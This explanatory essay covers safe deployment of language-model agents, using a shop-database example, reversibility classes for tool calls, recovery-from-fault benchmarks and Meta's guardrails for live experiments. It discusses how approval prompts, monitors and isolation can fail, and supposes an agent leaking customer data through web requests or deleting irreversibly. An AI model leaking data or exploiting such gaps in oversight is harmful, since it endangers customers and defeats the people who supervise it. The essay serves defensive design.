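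*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps several models of a car's dynamics and accepts a policy only if it meets the safety constraint in all of them. The learner started with recordings of real driving, and safety was measured by the energy the car lost in collisions. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed safe in three repeats, while a version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

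These results are evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator, though eight repeats on a model car are a small test. Yarden As and Andreas Krause co-wrote both papers and the ActSafe paper, so independent replication would help. Both experiments also relied on returning the car to the start after each episode. Such resets are difficult to arrange in practice, as Vignola and colleagues acknowledge, and a company can't put its customers back where they were before an agent's mistake.

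### An agent changes a shop's database

A language-model agent reads a task in ordinary language, calls tools such as a database or an email service, reads the results and decides what to do next. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to tidy its customer database while the shop stays open. The agent has to split the "name" column into first and last names, merge duplicate accounts and delete orders from before 2016.

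SafeOpt would need a measure of distance between the agent's actions. Suppose the agent means to delete a shop's orders from before 2016 but types 2026 instead. The command's text differs by one character, but the shop loses another ten years of orders. A Lipschitz bound based on the text would have to be so large that the agent could certify almost no other commands from one known to be safe. The agent could instead compare commands by the number of rows they would change, which it can count beforehand. But deleting the one row that holds the tax rate may do more damage than deleting 10,000 old orders.

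The agent can start some of the work on a small scale, as in a dose-escalation trial, by splitting 100 names and checking them before it splits 1,000. But it can't delete the old column in stages. Success with names is also hardly evidence that the agent will merge accounts correctly, whereas every result in such a trial concerns the same drug.

The shop can measure some harms, such as failed payments and error messages. But if the agent merges the records of two people called Maria Silva, each may be able to see the other's address without causing any error. As with the GPT-4o update, a limited release won't reveal a harm that nobody is measuring.

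It is also unclear how long the observation window should be. A broken payment page shows up within minutes, but a missing column may go unnoticed until somebody prepares the annual accounts. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, it may no longer have one that contains the column by then.

Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent whose job includes reading the customer table and looking things up on the web could send customer details to an outside website in a web request. A safety check applied to one action at a time would miss this, so the state has to record what the agent has already read.

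### Which actions can an agent take back?

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between undoing an agent's record of the conversation and undoing its effects on the world. The operator can always cut the record back to an earlier point, but whether anyone can reverse a change to the outside world depends on the action.

Some systems save checkpoints of both the agent's context and its working environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the two together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. This approach suits a test environment that the operator controls completely. Other systems reverse the agent's steps one at a time. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. For example, if the agent had reserved stock and then charged a customer, SagaLLM would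 refund the customer and then release the stock. But the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in agents with long-term memory, and says that rollback of effects outside the agent is even rarer.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, so that software can ask for human approval before calls that are hard to reverse. R0 calls only read. An R1 call can be reversed exactly, which requires that the previous state is fully recorded, the agent has permission to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An R2 call can be reversed except for a small difference that the user has agreed to accept. R4 includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't undo what its readers have learned. Unclassified tools also count as R4 by default.

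Of the 536 tools classified, 62% only read data. Of the other 203, 57% were rated R4. These are draft ratings, made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. Even people who have thought carefully about reversibility can easily overestimate it.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their software would have requested approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded through an action that the researchers could identify. The software would have requested approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have done so in 18. The software covered the other 11 because it treats web requests as possible leaks once the agent has read data.

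The software would also have requested approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. If a company's agents did 1,000 such tasks a day and each approval took a minute, the approvals would take about 26 hours of work a day. People under that pressure may approve requests without reading them. The replay can't show how often this would happen, because no person answered the requests. Cohen and colleagues warn that even careful reviewers can miss the danger in an unfamiliar plan.

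Undoing an action can itself cause harm. In one experiment, an agent's tool created a database table and someone else later added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but also erased that person's row. Likewise, if the shop restored last night's backup at noon, it would lose the morning's orders. In tests on text files, a method that merged the old version with later edits preserved other people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

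### When the agent doesn't know what it has done

Suppose the agent tells a payment service to charge a customer, the service does so, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault in 2,880 pairs of runs across 12 tasks. Each pair had one normal run and one in which the change went through but the agent never received the confirmation. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When they had completed the normal run in a pair, they finished the faulty one correctly, with nothing missing or duplicated, only 47% of the time.

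| Recovery method | Correct recovery | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | 43% | 53% |
| Try again with an identifying key | 53% | 45% |
| Keep a local log | 44% | 52% |

The key lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it, but only three of the 12 services supported this. Recovery was perfect on those three. The log helped very little because it recorded what the agent had sent but not whether the server had carried it out. The researchers deliberately excluded server checks from this method, so a log combined with such checks could do much better.

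One task was to change the structure of a database. Retrying never duplicated the change because the database rejected the second attempt. Even so, agents that simply retried recovered correctly in 52% of cases, compared with 73% for agents using keys. The agents also failed 40% of the runs on this task that had no connection problems.

The main study used two small open models (3 billion and 8 billion parameters), so its percentages are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do. Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial models. A better model could check whether a payment had gone through before retrying, but it would still need a service that reliably reports the payment's status. Faults that leave a change half finished are harder to handle, and all three methods broke down on them in the tasks tested.

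### Experiments connected to live services at Meta

A company could avoid many of these problems by giving the agent a complete copy of its systems to practise on. At Meta, complete copies are often impractical because the recommendation software depends on huge, constantly changing stores of data and on scarce computer chips. Engineers therefore test new code on recorded requests, but some of the code's calls still go to services that handle real users. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tests caused damage and how Meta now contains it.

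In one case, a code change sent wrongly arranged data to a shared prediction service, and the machines that received it stopped working until someone restarted them. In another, the recorded requests repeatedly triggered an old fault that ordinary traffic rarely reached. Automatic checks quickly detected the crashes but didn't show which experiment was responsible, so engineers had to work that out before they could stop it.

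Meta now uses three guardrails:

| Guardrail | How it works | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copies | Test traffic goes to a separate copy of a service | Over 200,000 abnormal shutdowns in 90 days, none directly affecting the programs serving users | Impractical for some services |
| Monitors | Software stops a test after repeated bad readings from the live service | Stopped about 5% of one service's experiments in three months | Too slow for instant damage |
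| Traffic pinning | Test requests reach only one designated group of machines | No estimate of harm avoided | Can overload that group |

Where isolated copies were possible, they used less than 1% of the capacity of the service they protected. Many of the 200,000 shutdowns were repeats of the same crash, so there were far fewer separate faults. The monitors typically stopped an experiment one or two minutes after the first bad reading. Some of the stopped experiments were probably harmless, because one disturbance in a shared service can stop several experiments at once.

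Traffic pinning limits how many machines a test can reach. When a single bad request can disable a machine, this limit matters more than the number of requests the test sends. A thousand bad requests may be a tiny share of a service's traffic, but they can disable a thousand machines if each goes to a different one. A company that gives an agent 1% of its traffic may therefore be exposing much more than 1% of its system.

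Faults continued after Meta introduced all three guardrails, but its measure of the resources those faults used up fell to zero over 81 days, with about as many experiments as in the period before. This is good evidence that the guardrails contained the faults, although Meta doesn't publish the absolute figures, and the measure leaves out failures without a recorded value.

Some side effects were unrelated to crashes. Replaying old requests made an outdated model appear still in use, which delayed its removal. Meta now limits the age of recorded requests. The wrongly arranged data also reappeared through other routes, because it was hard to find every service that could send it.

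### How far does staged exposure transfer?

Meta's results suggest that companies can use much the same safeguards for agents as for software. An isolated copy of a system contains a crash even if nobody predicted the cause, and using one doesn't require a Lipschitz bound or RKHS norm. A company could let an agent work first on a copied database and then on a few customers' records. It could also attach the agent's identity to every call so that monitors can stop the right agent. Kuaishou already puts similar limits on its AgentX agents.

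But these successes involve limited kinds of action. Meta's experiments replay recorded requests through code that stays the same during the test, and AgentX mostly adjusts a recommendation system. A general-purpose agent can write a new program, contact a new service or combine tools in a way nobody has tested. Isolation works only if it covers every route out, and Meta found it difficult to list the routes even for ordinary software. A monitor that takes a minute to react is also of little use against an agent that can send a confidential file in a second.

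The agent's tasks may change as well. If a company tries an agent on 1,000 tasks and sees no serious harm, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 cases of serious harm in the next million tasks. Even that estimate assumes the next million tasks resemble the first thousand. People tend to give an agent harder tasks once it has done well on easy ones, so the later tasks may be of kinds the trial didn't include.

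Better monitoring can help people notice known kinds of harm sooner, but it can't recall a message or detect a harm that nobody has defined. The objection that open-ended actions break the methods' assumptions therefore seems right for agents with broad access. A company can restore some of those assumptions for narrower agents by restricting their actions.

The shop could let its agent run only reviewed database scripts, in batches of 100 rows, with no internet access. Each script would save the old values and would not overwrite anything a person had changed since. The shop would keep the old "name" column until after the annual accounts, and a person would approve its deletion. These limits give the agent a small first dose, a longer observation window and a workable undo. But they also prevent it from dealing with problems that nobody foresaw when writing the scripts, and dealing with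 those problems may be why the shop wanted an agent.
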